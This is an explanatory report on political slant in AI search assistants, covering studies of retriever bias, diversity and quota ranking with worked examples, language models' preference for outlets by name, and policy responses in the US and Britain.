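Search systems can favour one side even when the collection of pages is balanced. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, from September 2026, tested six retrievers on a collection with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles about each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, each pair containing a left-leaning and a right-leaning question about the same aspect of the same story. In a pair about fairness, the left-leaning question asked whether a federal minimum wage of $10.10 was a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly.

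For each question, the researchers subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. All six retrievers returned results that leaned towards the questioner's side. The average difference between the two versions of a question ranged from 0.023 to 0.045 across retrievers. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the measure by 0.2, so the gap equals one such replacement in every four to nine pairs of questions. The effect is small but consistent. It remained after the researchers adjusted for partisan vocabulary, and questions from real Reddit users showed the same tendency.

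The result shows that each side's questions return slightly more of that side's articles, so an average over both sides' questions could look balanced. It therefore doesn't explain a lean that is the same for everyone. But if a model rewrote a neutral question in one side's terms, it would get a lopsided list. The auditor can test for this by comparing the results for the model's queries with those for the user's exact words.

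One possible correction is to search twice, with a query from each side, and merge the results. The researchers did not test this, but they did try to fix a separate problem, in which answers to health questions ranked lower when the questions were written in African American Language. Translating the questions into mainstream English did not close the gap, so rewriting a query may not remove the influence of its original wording.

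#### Ranking for diversity

A search system can also count political variety as part of a page's value. Suppose the search finds six pages on the minimum wage, with relevance scored from 0 to 1 and leaning at −0.5, 0 or +0.5:

| Page | Leaning | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 0.95 |
| B | Left | 0.93 |
| C | Left | 0.92 |
| D | Centre | 0.90 |
| E | Right | 0.85 |
| F | Right | 0.60 |

The system will give the model four of them. Ranking by relevance alone selects A, B, C and D. A simple diversity rule starts with A and then repeatedly adds the page with the highest value of:

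relevance + 0.2 × average distance in leaning from the pages already chosen

Page E comes next, with a score of 0.85 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.05, ahead of D at 1.00 and B at 0.93. The rule then adds B and D.

| Method | Pages | Average relevance | Average leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | A, B, C, D | 0.925 | −0.375 |
| Diversity rule | A, E, B, D | 0.908 | −0.125 |
| Two from each side | A, B, E, F | 0.833 | 0 |

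The diversity rule removes two-thirds of the lean with little loss of relevance, because E is nearly as relevant as C. A strict quota removes all of the lean but has to include F, a much less relevant page. *PRISM (2025)* describes the same trade-off in tests on news articles, where its measure of political distance preserved more relevance than competing measures at the same level of diversity.

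Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested how a quota on search results affects a model's answers. For each of 210 disputed questions, they added accurate documents to the search collection, all arguing for one side. A small classifier labelled the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral. A program then passed two for, two against and one neutral to the model, looking as far down as rank 50 if necessary. Another model scored each answer as +1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against). The table gives Claude Opus 4.8's average scores when the added documents made up about 19% of those on each topic, the highest share tested.

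| What the researchers changed | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Quota | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The quota accounted for most of the reduction, since an instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from the sources. The full method also greatly reduced the shift in both directions in three of four other models. In the fourth, Gemma, it greatly reduced the shift when the added documents argued in favour, but the shift in the other direction was small to begin with. Labelling 20 documents took about 1.5% as long as writing an answer on a graphics processor, or 16% as long on an ordinary processor.

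These scores measure balance, not accuracy. The researchers chose questions with no single accepted answer, for which an average near zero is a reasonable goal. If someone asks whether the 2020 election was stolen, the same quota would call for two pages saying that it was. An operator would need to exclude questions of settled fact and decide who judges what is settled. The classifier also makes mistakes, mainly by confusing documents that support a position with documents that oppose it.

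*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* aims at the answer's lean instead of the list's. It first estimates how much each position in the list affects a given model:

predicted lean of answers = w₁ × lean of first page + w₂ × lean of second page + …

It then chooses the most relevant pages that keep the predicted lean within a limit. Suppose the first three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the list has one left-leaning page (−1), one right-leaning page (+1) and one centrist page (0). With the left-leaning page first and the right-leaning page second, the predicted lean is −0.2. Switching those two pages changes it to +0.2.

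The formula predicted the lean for new lists in 17 of 24 settings, and the method substantially reduced the lean in most of them. But the weights differ between models, so an operator must re-estimate them after changing models. The test questions had two equally plausible answers and no correct one, so the results can't show whether the method reduced accuracy.

### The model's preference for certain outlets

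The model itself makes the last selection. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, using 1,340 news events from 2024. For each event, they gave a model one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, with the outlets' names, and a neutral question that both articles could answer. The model had to write an answer and cite only one of the articles. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated the experiment five times.

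Their index subtracts right-leaning citations from left-leaning ones, divides by the total and multiplies by 100. An index of 10 means 55 left-leaning citations and 45 right-leaning ones in every hundred. All five models had a positive index, from 5.0 to 10.6. For six conventional retrievers ranking the same articles, it ranged from −2.8 to 1.6.

The models' preference is small compared with the gaps in Yang's data, where left-leaning outlets received between about 20 and 48 times as many citations as right-leaning ones, depending on the company. The highest index corresponds to a ratio of only 1.24 to 1. If these models are typical, the final choice between two equally relevant articles can explain only a small part of such a gap. The published confidence intervals are too narrow, because they reflect only the variation between runs on the same events. A different set of 1,340 events could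 by chance move an index by up to about 5 points.

#### Names or text

To find out why the models preferred left-leaning articles, the researchers removed the outlets' names and then swapped them, so that each article carried the other outlet's name. The index still counted each article under its original side.

| Model | Real names | No names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
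| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 |

Swapping the names would leave the index unchanged if only the text mattered, and would reverse its sign but not change its size if only the names mattered. Dai and colleagues conclude that names are the main cause, and the table supports this for four of the models. GPT-4o is an exception, because its index stayed positive after the swap and more than half of it remained when there were no names. Half the difference between the first and last columns estimates the effect of names, and half their sum estimates the effect of the text. For GPT-4o, the estimates are 3.2 for names and 5.9 for text, so the text mattered more.

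The models identified an article's political side much more accurately from the outlet's name than from the text. GPT-4o was right 64% of the time when it saw only the text, and almost always right when it saw only the name. Swapping outlet names barely affected the conventional retrievers, which mainly match a page's words or meaning to the question.

Changing which article the questions were based on moved GPT-4o's index nearly five times as much as swapping the names did. The index rose to 24.4 when the researchers had GPT-4o write each question from the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −6.7 when it used the right-leaning article, a range of 31 points. Political wording doesn't explain the whole range, because an article will usually answer a question based on it better than another article does.

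*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in tests of 12 models on 3,855 news events. Each model chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially, and when the names were swapped, many choices followed the names. Most models, particularly the larger ones, preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. They also tended to pass over right-leaning articles when the names were hidden, so the text had some influence here too.

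Both studies used small or older models and gave them only two or three articles. An auditor can run the same test on a current model by pasting in pages from a real search, first with the correct names, then without names, and finally with the names swapped.

#### Telling the model to be fair

Asking a model not to be biased didn't work in either study. Dai and colleagues tried two instructions, one asking for unbiased citations and the other telling the model to analyse each article's possible bias before answering. The preference for left-leaning articles grew in nearly every case. Khan and colleagues found that such an instruction had little effect and sometimes made the preference stronger.

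More specific prompts may do better. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, showed models the same article under different outlets' names and asked whether it leaned left or right. The outlet's name changed the models' answers, even when the researchers had invented the outlet. They then used an automated search to find prompts that significantly reduced this effect. But a prompt that works for labelling articles may not work for choosing sources.

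#### Hiding the names

In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, removing source names lowered every model's index, by 44% for GPT-4o and 79% for Llama. A company could hide the names while the model selects pages and restore them when it displays the links. The researchers advise against this because names help a model distinguish a reputable newspaper from an unreliable site. They did not measure how much accuracy would fall.

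*Whose Facts Win? (2026)* gave models conflicting information from different kinds of sources. The models trusted governments most, then newspapers, and ordinary people and social media users least. Without source names, they could no longer make this distinction, and a campaign site posing as a local newspaper would look much like a real one. But names don't fully protect a model, because the owner of such a site can choose one that sounds trustworthy.

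As a compromise, the system could first filter the pages for reliability, then hide the names only from the model that chooses among the rest. An auditor could test this by asking questions with known answers, including some for which the search returns false pages, and counting the errors with names shown and with names hidden. Hiding names would be worthwhile if it lowered the index and barely increased errors. The result would still depend on which ratings the filter used.

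### Official sources and labels for readers

For some election questions, a company can avoid choosing among news outlets by sending users to an official or nonpartisan source. OpenAI does this through arrangements with the Associated Press for vote counts and Democracy Works for voting rules. A question about a registration deadline has a correct answer, so political balance among the sources adds nothing. But official sources don't guarantee good answers. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, assistants cited mainly government sites for ordinary voters' questions, yet many of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

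OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare accuracy before and after the change. An auditor could do this by asking a set of questions with verified answers twice, once with the official source and once without it. Relying on one provider also means that its mistakes reach every user, so the company needs a second source to check against. Official sites can't settle whether the minimum wage should rise. A labour department may state the current rate neutrally but describe the effects of a rise in a way that reflects the views of the government in office.

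Labels inform the reader without changing the sources. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Aslett and colleagues showed some participants ratings from an earlier version of NewsGuard's browser extension in their search results and social media feeds. On average, the labels did not measurably improve the quality of the news people read or reduce their false beliefs, although the heaviest readers of unreliable sites may have improved. Labels in an assistant's answer might have even less effect, because many users never open the links. Readers also learn nothing from labels about outlets the assistant left out. Stating who owns a site would be less open to dispute than rating it, and would help most with campaign sites that look like newspapers.

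### Who has a reason to act

Companies have little commercial reason to correct a tilt if users don't notice it. Yang examined 1,534 Search Arena comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant link with the user's choice. Users preferred longer answers more often.

This doesn't prove that users are indifferent. Most of the questions weren't political, so few users had reason to care about an outlet's politics, and many may not have looked at the links. Yang also cites an experiment in which adding citations increased people's trust in an answer even when the citations were invalid or irrelevant. Still, the result suggests that a company would neither gain nor lose many users by changing its mix of sources. Pressure to correct a tilt would have to come from elsewhere,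 such as publishers, outside auditors or governments.

US federal rules barely address how AI search assistants choose sources. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It doesn't cover the assistants that the public uses, and it sets no standard for the mix of outlets. Its neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output, which would be hard to apply to an unintended lean in a search index. The Federal Trade Commission's warning to Apple was more relevant, but it depended on what the company had promised its users.

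In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has special powers over Google's search business, including AI Overviews. Measures it proposed in January 2026 would let publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews while staying in ordinary search results, and would require Google to rank businesses fairly. These measures affect which pages Google's AI can use and how it ranks them, but they address market power, not political balance. An opt-out could increase a tilt if outlets on one side used it more often, so an auditor should measure the slant of the sources before and after publishers can opt out.
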